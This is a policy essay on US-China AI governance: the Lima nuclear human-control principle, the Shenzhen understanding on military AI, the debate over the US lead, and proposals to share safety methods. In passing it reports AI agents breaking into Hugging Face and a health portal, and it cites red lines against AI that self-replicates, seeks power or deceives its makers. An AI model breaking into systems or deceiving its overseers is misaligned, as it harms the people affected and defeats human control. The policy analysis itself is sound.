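The Lima principle clearly rules out a computer that fires missiles without an order, because the computer would be making the decision itself. Orders given in advance are harder to classify. Suppose a leader programs a computer in peacetime to retaliate if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. A human has made the decision, but perhaps years before the attack. The principle does not specify when the human must decide, so a government could argue that it allows such a machine.

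The United States used broader wording in 2022, when it promised to keep a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. "Informing" includes warning and advice, and "executing" includes transmission and launch. AI could still be used in those steps, since the promise requires only that a person take part in the critical ones.

### A human decision on a false warning

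A hypothetical case illustrates the gap. Two nuclear powers are in a standoff at sea, and one uses an AI system to read its satellite data. No country has fired a volley of nuclear missiles at another, so the engineers had to train the system on simulations. The system classifies an unusual pattern of reflected sunlight as the launch of twenty missiles and displays a match of 98 per cent.

Suppose an AI system mistakenly detects an incoming nuclear attack. The duty officers cannot see how it reached this result, and they have about two minutes to pass it on. Another program ranks the president's options and displays a warning that the country's land-based missiles may be lost in twelve minutes. The president asks how sure the officers are, is told "98 per cent", and orders a launch. The government has started a nuclear war by mistake while keeping to the Lima principle, because a human controlled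 the decision throughout.

The president misunderstood the number. It measures how closely the signals resemble a launch. The chance that an attack is under way also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose the system catches every real attack and raises a false alarm about once in a thousand days. If the chance of an attack on a calm day is one in a million, only about one warning in a thousand is real, and the president should wait. But if a crisis raises the daily chance to one in a thousand, the same warning is as likely to be real as false. A leader therefore has much weaker grounds for dismissing a false alarm in a crisis than in calm times, and is under more pressure to act.

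Human control over nuclear launches is still valuable because a president can telephone the other capital, or wait for the first explosion if the country's submarines would survive to retaliate. A machine with authority to launch would do neither unless designed to. The principle of human control therefore guards against an automatic launch, but it does little to help a person with bad information and no time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, wartime pressure could lead commanders to rely on machine recommendations. Liao also said there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

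AI could still be useful in warning systems. A good system might recognise the reflected sunlight that tired officers had mistaken for missiles, or give a leader a few more minutes to think. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, the Chinese scholar Sun (2026) considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) unrealistic and wants both governments to weigh the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

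### How much the Lima statement is worth

The strongest point in the statement's favour is that China had never said this before, as NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted. Sullivan concedes that the statement may sound easy to agree on, but argues that nothing is easy to agree on with the Chinese government, and that this one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. The negotiations surprised outsiders, and an analyst writing for CEPA asked who knew that the rivals "were even on speaking terms" about this.

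The statement also required little of either country, since neither had to give up a weapon or reveal how its command system works. In Lima, Sullivan called it a foundation for further work on nuclear risk and AI safety, and said "you need to start somewhere". He had negotiated it, so he had reason to praise it. But McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and now wants "maximum pressure" on Beijing through export controls, also calls it sensible and important in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*.

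Critics can argue that the promise was easy to make because it changed nothing. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. The United States had already made a stricter commitment in 2022, and there is no sign that China was planning an automatic launch system. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check compliance, but that matters less here than it would for most promises, because few leaders would want to give their greatest power to a computer.

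The more serious objection is that the sentence leaves out warning and advice, where AI is far more likely to be used and where a mistake could mislead the person in control. McGuire adds that the agreement is not a model for harder ones. He thinks nuclear use is probably "a class of one", because there is no other military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

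The statement restrains little, because it forbids something neither side seems to have wanted. Its value as a first step depends on what the two governments add to it, and they have added very little in two years. They had an obvious opportunity on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The last promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the declaration does not mention AI or human control.

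Repeating the Lima sentence would have brought in Russia with almost no downside. The declaration sets no timetable for the nuclear dialogue, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Perhaps Russia still objects to the language, or perhaps nobody proposed it.

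Sun has the most developed Chinese proposal for building on Lima. He suggests that China and the United States encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and promote it jointly at the United Nations. They could also extend it to other strategic weapons with a strong deterrent effect, once experts have identified those weapons in unofficial talks. Britain and France should be easy to persuade, since they had accepted broader wording by early 2023, but Russia would be harder.

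Sun also wants to develop the principle into working rules. Experts from both countries would divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, much as the table above does, identify the risks at each step, and look for red lines that both governments could accept. One such rule (an illustration, not Sun's own example) might require officers to use a different type of sensor to confirm any warning that comes from an AI system alone before it reaches a leader. Such a rule would have helped the president in the invented case, which the Lima sentence did not.

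The two sides would have to tell each other something about how their systems work to agree on rules for each step, and Sun admits that such openness is hard to achieve in the near term. For now, he advises the two governments to promote the principle they already share and not to rush into substantive military talks. This advice is realistic, but it postpones the more useful half of his proposal.

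### The Shenzhen understanding

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described the scope of the understanding in more than one way in the same CNBC interview, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. He also said SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

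If a general approves an attack on a port and a thousand drones then choose their own targets there, the general has complied with a rule that requires human involvement only in launching the operation. A rule that requires human involvement in any military decision would also require a person to take part in choosing every target. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"), a Czech report from Centrum.cz, raises the same problem and notes that the American administration has not explained how much human involvement is enough.

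"Major" is just as unclear. If it refers to the size of an attack, firing one missile at an early-warning satellite is minor, even though it could lead to nuclear war. If it refers to the consequences, commanders have to predict them before they know whether the rule applies. The word is probably meant to exempt defensive weapons, such as ships' guns that must shoot down incoming missiles within seconds. Bessent did not say whether a cyberattack by AI agents on a power grid would count as major. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has defined a major action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

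Bessent also spoke of humans being "involved", whereas the Lima sentence requires human "control". An officer who switches on a system and watches it work is involved, but may not understand what it is doing or be able to stop it in time. The Shenzhen understanding may therefore require less human control than the Lima sentence, though it covers far more military activity.

According to VOA, no statement released after the talks included the understanding. Xi's remark about human control in Xinhua's readout is consistent with Bessent's account but does not mention military operations. If China broke the understanding, the United States could cite only a television interview with Bessent, its own treasury secretary, as evidence that it existed.

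Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, McGuire claimed that nuclear use was the only military use of AI that either government would agree to limit. If Bessent is right about the understanding, Xi has now accepted a limit on AI in conventional warfare too. But the terms are so loose that neither military has to give up anything it wants. The understanding will properly test McGuire's claim only if the two sides define "major" and "involved" strictly enough to rule out a weapon that one of them is building.

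### What the two militaries are doing

Eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Pentagon set deadlines for a new headquarters for drone and robot warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that Trump should receive a nominee for commander by 7 January. It would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named the planning effort Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army in armour.

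The command is still a proposal. Trump can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted its own version. Without waiting for either, the Army plans to speed up fielding autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028.

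This does not in itself break the Shenzhen understanding. An unmanned aircraft can have a human pilot on the ground, and an autonomous vehicle may be autonomous only in its driving. It is hard to say how many of these systems would count as autonomous weapons because, as Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the term has no agreed definition.

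But large numbers of cheap drones make close human control difficult. If one officer spent thirty seconds checking each of a thousand drone strikes, the checks would take more than eight hours. The military would need hundreds of officers, or would have to let one officer approve strikes in batches. Approving the whole operation once would take less work, and it would also fit the least demanding reading of what Bessent said.

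There is less public evidence about China. Liao told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries. This should carry less weight than a Pentagon memo because it comes from one analyst in Washington describing a secretive military. But it fits Sullivan's warning that both militaries are shortening the time they take to decide, which raises the risk that an AI system sets off a conflict nobody intended. Each side pushes the other to decide faster, because a commander who expects the enemy to act within two minutes cannot take ten. Even if a human remains involved in every decision on both sides, they could have less and less time to think.

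Both governments have been more willing to make promises to each other than to a wider group. China declined to sign the Seoul text but accepted a narrower one from Biden two months later. Biden tried both routes, with a political declaration open to all countries and the talks that led to the agreement in Lima. Trump still opposes global rules, but Bessent presented the understanding with Xi as a major achievement of the trip. Two-country agreements are easier to reach because only two leaders have to accept the words, but they leave out Russia and every other nuclear power, the countries Sun wants to bring in.

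## The view that the United States should first keep its lead

Bessent relies on America's technological lead, rather than agreements like the Shenzhen understanding, to protect the United States. On 20 November 2026 he said that American laboratories had to keep that lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were already playing a part in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Many American officials and analysts agree that the lead comes first, but they disagree about what to do with it. For most of 2026 Trump wanted no new limits on AI. McGuire, the former Biden official, wants to widen the lead and then negotiate narrow safety terms from a stronger position.

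### The argument for the lead

This view rests on the claim that the leader in AI gains lasting economic and military power. According to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the benefits. If banks and hospitals around the world built their software on American chips and models, for example, switching to Chinese ones would be expensive, and American companies would earn the money to build the next generation. The government's web page on the plan describes the aim as turning the present advantage into "an enduring global alliance".

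The White House compares this contest to the space race, which is a weak analogy for lasting advantage because other countries still built rockets and satellites after Americans reached the Moon first. McGuire has a better argument, which doesn't require a permanent lead. He calls modern AI models the most powerful hacking weapons ever created and says their capability doubles every four months. At that rate, the eight-month lead he credits to the United States would make American models about four times as capable as Chinese ones. As the gap narrows, China can threaten the United States more easily and Chinese companies take more of the market.

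Supporters also argue that Chinese leadership would be worse for the United States and its allies. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, said in a Carnegie Endowment interview that if China dominated the world's AI systems, it would build the values of the Chinese Communist Party into them. The *Action Plan* recommends that a federal testing centre check Chinese models for party talking points and censorship. McGuire worries more about force, and thinks Chinese cyberattacks and military operations that use AI may soon be the largest threat to the United States and its allies. *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, goes furthest and warns of losing humanity's technological future to "a ruthless and oppressive regime".

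Kahl and McGuire both served under Biden, so the fear of Chinese dominance is not confined to Trump's party. But this fear is a reason to prevent Chinese dominance, which is a more modest aim than securing American dominance, because neither country could end up dominating. Xi said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Supporters of keeping the US lead would reply that China says this because it is behind.

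The third premise is that limits bind only the side that obeys them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Johnson was talking about rules for American companies alone. A limit that both countries accepted would slow China too, unless China cheated, so the case against mutual limits rests on distrust. Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, expresses this distrust in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), where he finds it ironic that Beijing calls on both countries to "honor our words" while it steals American intellectual property.

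The White House distrusts international bodies as well. In its *Action Plan*, quoted in WorldECR (2025), it complains that too many of their efforts promote "burdensome regulations" or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape surveillance standards.

Supporters conclude that the lead is the main safeguard. The analyst Bill Drexel believes that only a clear American lead will ensure a safe future, according to the Washington Examiner. But even if all three premises are true, it follows only that losing the lead would be dangerous, and the United States could still have a disaster while ahead.

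### No new limits

Trump gave the simplest version of the doctrine in September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slowdown. He told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that warnings about the technology were exaggerated. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

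At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about global warming. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, as quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. That week, leaders of more than 20 countries signed a call for binding safety measures for advanced AI, but the United States and China did not sign it. Two days after the speech, Trump entered talks with Xi wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and expecting no guardrails to result, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

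The administration opposed any rule that might slow American companies down, but it acknowledged some dangers. The *Action Plan* has sections on making AI systems easier to understand and control, testing them for national security risks, preparing the government for AI incidents and investing in biosecurity. It also contains warnings about theft and misuse of American technology.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that executives who wanted to slow down should "go ahead". He admitted he did not see what they saw in their laboratories, and said he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But he told them to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He also suspected their motives, because a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous legal claims.

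Sacks's answer is hard to reconcile with Johnson's. If a country that slows down alone will lose to its rival, a company that slows down alone has the same problem, and its nearest rivals are other American companies. Some executives may accept the loss. Amodei said that Anthropic would let outside evaluators into its laboratories whatever others did. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and by Johnson's reasoning, few companies would be likely to delay one while their competitors carried on.

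### McGuire's plan to negotiate from strength

McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in Trump's first term. Unlike Trump, he thinks the United States will eventually need an agreement with China. Both countries would suffer if terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon, and he expects preventing this to require cooperation. But he opposes seeking an agreement now, while China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating.

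McGuire sees three ways to change this. The United States could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope it behaves well. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes through which Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle advanced chips. McGuire thinks only the last is responsible. He estimates that Chinese firms will produce about 2 per cent as much computing power as American firms in 2026, and that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four months.

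McGuire would accept some restraint on American AI, but only after the United States had pulled further ahead. Until then, talks would continue only on safety, and American negotiators would refuse to discuss export controls. As the gap widened, Beijing would come to see American AI as a grave threat and would value even modest limits on it. The United States could then offer such limits in return for limits on China. Beijing would comply for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating and help Washington punish it.

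The weakest part of this plan is the prediction of how China would react. McGuire himself reports that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also believe that concessions to the United States weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. Leaders who believed this would be unlikely to sign an agreement when they were furthest behind. They might put everything into catching up, as the Soviet Union did after 1962. It built missiles until it had rough parity with the United States, then agreed to limit them in 1972. The security dilemma is another reason to expect this reaction, since McGuire's plan works by making China more afraid.

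McGuire could answer that China is already trying as hard as it can to catch up, so more pressure would slow it down without making it try harder. This may be right about companies that cannot get enough chips, but it is less convincing about the government, which could still spend more on its own chip industry or on espionage. McGuire also says an agreement today would be "impossible to verify", but does not explain how better American models would later detect China cheating with a secret model.

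Bessent thinks the American lead is already large enough to get China to negotiate. During the Beijing summit in May, he said that it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. He did not think there would be any talks if China were leading. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) also quotes his plan to put American best practices and values into AI "and then roll those out to the world". China has agreed to talk while behind, under both Biden and Trump. But it has not accepted a limit on what it may build, so there is no evidence yet that the American lead can secure one.

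The administration has followed McGuire's advice only in part. Lawder reports that by the time of the Beijing summit it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy one of Nvidia's better chips, the H200. It then tightened the rules in November. According to KJZZ, Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell none, but that the Chinese would then make their own.

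### The case against the talks

Sceptics of the official dialogue think China will use it to get chips, to gain time or to learn American methods. McGuire argues the point about chips most fully. Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called American export controls the greatest constraint on their AI development, and Chinese diplomats pressed the point in Geneva. McGuire therefore expects Beijing to use Washington's desire for talks to extract concessions, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

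Even supporters of dialogue accept much of this. A May article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, calls scepticism about the talks appropriate and says that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises. But Geneva was a single meeting, and McGuire was writing before the talks resumed. In September China agreed to an incident channel without getting any chips in return. In November Xi met Trump three days after the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to chips. China has kept talking without getting chips, though it may still hope for them.

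The worry is that Beijing will use meetings to stall while its laboratories catch up, much as Kuo Yu-jen thought it was doing in the wider relationship. Talks gain China time only if the United States holds something back for their sake. Postponing new export controls to protect the mood before a summit would therefore be a mistake. If Washington tightened the controls anyway, the meetings would take up little more than officials' time.

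Technical talks carry a greater risk that China will learn something it can use. An engineer testing whether a model can break into a bank has to know how to get the model to hack as well as it can, and a rival could use that knowledge to build a better hacking tool. McGuire believes that Beijing sees AI safety dialogues as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. The danger depends on what the officials share. For example, a channel for discussing incidents need not reveal how anyone trains or tests a model.

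Sceptics also doubt that China would keep an agreement. McGuire says its record on arms control commitments is poor, though he gives no examples. He adds that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within nine months. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel sees "limited prospects for substantive cooperation between the superpowers" on AI in warfare.

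Brookings objects that McGuire judges a dialogue about reducing risk as if it were an arms control negotiation. The two sides could exchange useful information without limiting anyone's models, and it would then matter much less whether China would obey a treaty. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because McGuire also thinks a dialogue could build relationships and prepare for later negotiations. He doubts that it would change the Chinese government's priorities, and Brookings does not expect the next phase of talks to produce even agreed red lines.

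### What a lead of months can buy

*America First Meets Safety First*, published in *AI Frontiers*, argues that Chinese developers match the best American systems within months and that China will inevitably build advanced AI. On this view, the US lead can delay a dangerous Chinese model but not prevent one. McGuire replies that the size of the gap is a policy choice, and calls two years "an eternity in AI development".

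Even a lead of a few months can be useful if the leader uses it to strengthen its defences. Lawder reports that after Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious flaws in widely used software, the Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to repair their systems and planned to help smaller banks next. If a Chinese model with the same skill appears six months later, it will find fewer flaws to exploit. This is the best evidence that a lead can improve safety, but the safety comes from the repairs, so a country could be a year ahead and still leave its banks exposed.

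Whoever is ahead could also give up part of the lead to test a new model for longer before releasing it. Trump's September position ruled this out as a national policy, because he wanted to keep the whole lead.

Critics also think that pursuing the lead is itself dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the aggressive American approach could trigger a conflict and disrupt progress towards global safety rules. McGuire would answer that letting China catch up would make American security depend on Beijing's goodwill. Both could be right, since a policy that weakens China may also make it more willing to take risks in a crisis.

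### Accidents at home

Leading in AI does not protect a country from its own accidents. Agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal, and other laboratories later reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The leading country may even face more of this danger than its rival, because its engineers are the first to run each more capable kind of model and so the first to discover how it fails.

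The administration says companies can police themselves under existing law. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on 29 September Trump said he and the heads of leading AI companies had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews. External reviews could catch problems that a company's own staff miss or choose not to report. Fear of lawsuits should also help, as Sacks suggested, but a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. The accord is a better answer than Trump's earlier one about a strong and smart president, though a promise to self-police is weakest when a company is racing to release a model.

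### Trump's "moderate regulations"

Trump's position shifted in November. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to be very careful" with them. He also opposed any form of regulation that would "stifle" it. Hürriyet Daily News quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust regulation". The first wording would leave room for strict American rules or a strict bargain with China, which the second would rule out.

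On the same day he told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In September he would accept no guardrail except the president, but now he accepted that AI needed some rules and proposed to work on them with the country he was racing. Shakil, Martinez and Rozen (2026) report in *Trump* that the Chinese embassy in Washington responded by calling for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The embassy did not say that Xi had agreed to regulation.

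Events at home may explain part of the change. KJZZ reports that Trump was under pressure from growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But he had not given up competing with China. At the 20 November press conference where he promised "joint guardrails", he also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

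Trump's new position is closer to McGuire's than his old one was, since both men can now imagine some limits that China also accepts. But McGuire would probably think the offer premature. He wanted the United States to widen its lead first, and Trump made the offer three days after his administration announced the new chip restrictions, long before they could have had much effect.

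## The view that the two sides should share safety methods without bargaining

McGuire's plan and Trump's "joint guardrails" both point towards a bargain in which each country accepts a limit because the other does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, but that the two governments can make AI safer without them. He calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

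### Safety in parallel

Each country would test its models and build safeguards to protect itself, whatever the other did. Governments and companies would make the most important decisions at home. Talks would help engineers on both sides get better at making models safe, since an accident with either country's model could harm people in the other. The talks would also show each government what the other was doing about safety. Sheehan expects that leaders without that information will assume their rival has given up on safety to win, which gives them a reason to cut corners too.

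None of this requires trust. If Chinese officials say they take a risk "very seriously", the Americans cannot take their word for it, but Sheehan thinks they can tell from a long conversation whether the officials have studied the problem. Someone who can explain why last year's test missed a dangerous ability has probably done some work on the problem. This is better evidence of competence than of intentions, as Sheehan accepts, because a government could understand a risk perfectly and still decide to take it.

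Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, in a July 2026 Brookings article, see the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a model. They argue that each country had its own reasons to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and that the two sides negotiated only when and how to say so. But that one sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so even announcing what both sides already do can take hard bargaining.

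Sheehan expects each side to learn from the other. Research on frontier safety is more established in the United States, but Chinese regulators have run a mandatory registration and testing system for four years, and Sheehan finds that it did not dramatically slow Chinese companies. Sheehan would not copy the system, because much of it controls speech, but thinks Americans could learn from how it operates. In May, Bessent talked of a more one-sided exchange, in which American best practices would be rolled out to the world. If the Americans came only to teach, Chinese officials would have little reason to describe their own methods.

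### What to share and what to withhold

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would start with tests for the most extreme risks. Cars go through crash tests before they go on sale, and Singer wants a similar baseline for AI. Setting one is harder for AI because developers keep updating a model after release and users keep discovering new things it can do. Singer thinks the conversation became possible only recently, once Chinese laboratories began testing for the same dangers. When Shanghai AI Lab ran its own evaluations for extreme risks, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's.

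The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. Singer opposes sharing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge of biology that they feed into models.

MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from government agencies to meet regularly under a permanent arrangement, and perhaps to promise to contact each other about urgent events between meetings. Neither side would owe anything for what it received. The agenda would include hacking and weapons, but also ordinary unreliability, such as defective code or a mistaken recommendation that disables a power grid. The experts would discuss how to keep models inside test environments and how to secure open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander would not press China to stop releasing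 such models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies.

Even a careful exchange of safety methods can reveal sensitive information. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) distinguishes between revealing how to build a dangerous system and revealing how capable a country's systems already are. The second is harder to prevent. If a company discloses that it has started testing for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may infer that its models are close to having it. If one delegation talks mostly about cyberattacks, the other may conclude that the first has seen its models improve at them. This complicates Sheehan's view, because talks that show each government what the other is testing for will also reveal something about what the other has built.

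Applied to the likely subjects, these limits might look like this:

| Subject | Could share | Would hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for biological misuse | Which dangers to test for, and at what stage | Specialist knowledge and prompts that produce dangerous answers |
| Red teams | How to choose testers and organise their work | Working attacks on a current model |
| Incidents | Which safeguard failed and what would have stopped the agent | Flaws that nobody has repaired, and details of unreleased models |
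| Security | General standards for developers | How a company protects its model's parameters |

### A technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer

Sheehan imagines a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, and thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. His numbers are only illustrative, but the trade-off can be roughly calculated if "safer" means that Chinese models do a quarter less accidental harm to the United States, and "more capable" means that China can do 2 per cent more deliberate harm with them. If the expected accidental harm is 100 units a year, sharing the technique prevents 25 units. It adds 25 units of deliberate harm only if the expected deliberate harm is already 1,250. The United States therefore gains by sharing unless it expects China's deliberate harm to be more than twelve and a half times the accidental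 harm.

The effect on the American lead would also be small. If capability doubles every four months, as McGuire says, a 2 per cent gain equals about three and a half days of progress. Ten such techniques would take about five weeks off the eight-month lead that McGuire says the United States has.

But harm may not rise smoothly with capability. If a model falls just short of being able to break into a power grid, a gain of 2 per cent could be enough. A safety technique might also lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, or to give it more control over important systems, which could increase accidents. If the model is open-weight, a terrorist could remove the safeguards and keep the extra capability.

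The two percentages are also hard to know in advance. Guest and Williams cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. This makes the model easier to control and therefore more useful to anyone who has it, including an army. Safety research on how models work internally seems to have helped other researchers build models that can handle longer texts. An official deciding years earlier whether to share that research would have struggled to predict this.

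Some subjects are easier to judge. Guest and Williams suggest sharing methods for keeping AI systems safe when they interact. These methods are unlikely to make any single system much more capable. In the "flash crash" of 2010, even fairly simple trading programs damaged financial markets by reacting to each other. Neither country can fully solve this problem alone if its systems have to deal with the other's.

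Sheehan wants someone to monitor the balance between safety and capability, but does not say who. Singer thinks the American government should consult the companies that build frontier models, because they know the models best, but should bear in mind that they have interests of their own. A company might exaggerate the danger of sharing a method that would help its Chinese competitors. Security officials might also be too cautious, because the person who approved an exchange is easy to blame for a leak, while nobody can identify the accident that sharing would have prevented.

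Guest and Williams do not say how to weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks, but call for more analysis. When a technique seems too risky to share, Sheehan suggests discussing broader approaches to testing instead, which reveals less but also gives engineers less to use.

### What unofficial talks have produced

Experts outside government have held such talks since October 2019, when the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The American participants include the former officials Ryan Hass and David Edelman, and the Chinese participants include Xiao Qian. Two private foundations,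 Berggruen and Minderoo, funded the dialogue.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that by April 2024 the two teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi said much the same seven months later. Sullivan was already seeking such a statement in 2023, but the dialogue may have helped by showing that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the idea. Members of both delegations have also published work on military AI, including Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

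The dialogue's best-known product is a glossary. A speaker at a Brookings (2025) event explained that the participants found early on that they could not understand each other's positions precisely without knowing what the other side meant by its terms. Each team wrote its own definitions, which appear side by side. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gained nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the work was also about understanding "why we define things differently".

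The American definition of existential risk shows why this is useful. It covers any event that would permanently harm a fifth of the world's population or make half of global infrastructure immediately unusable. Many researchers reserve the term for human extinction or a collapse humanity could never recover from. A Chinese negotiator who knew only the narrower meaning could badly misjudge what an American was proposing to prevent.

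The glossary's definition of "meaningful human control" is also more demanding than anything Trump and Xi have published about military AI. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to have enough information to know their actions are lawful.

A second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, convened the first session. Geoffrey Hinton and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying have joined later ones. Each session ended with a joint statement:

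| Date | Place | Main points of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| March 2024 | Beijing | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| September 2024 | Venice | AI safety as a "global public good"; emergency agreements; research on verification |
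| July 2025 | Shanghai | Evidence that AI systems can deceive; red lines that an international body could help verify |
| April 2026 | London | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological misuse that rely on AI |

The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, reports that the scientists presented the Beijing statement to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". The scientists go further than Sheehan by asking for limits, but the US and Chinese governments have not put any of these red lines into a joint text.

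Some of the same people work on joint research. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, with Casper and Mindermann (2026) as lead writers, sets out a shared list of research priorities. Its steering committee includes Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and Chris Meserole, a founding member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The contributors met on 18 and 19 May 2026, just after Trump's visit to Beijing, and took part as individuals. In biosecurity, the American non-profit NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have issued a joint statement on keeping non-state groups from misusing modern biology.

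All this shows that American and Chinese experts can agree on a good deal, but these experts chose to attend. Yaqi Li argues in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that the Americans in these dialogues and the advisers who brief Congress on AI work in largely separate professional circles. Li found no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. Chinese institutions are closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes it harder for foreigners to tell whether they speak independently.

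Edelman defends the experts' distance from government in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), arguing that they can explore an idea safely because governments can deny any connection with it, and that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" of their own.

### Whether an exchange would change anything

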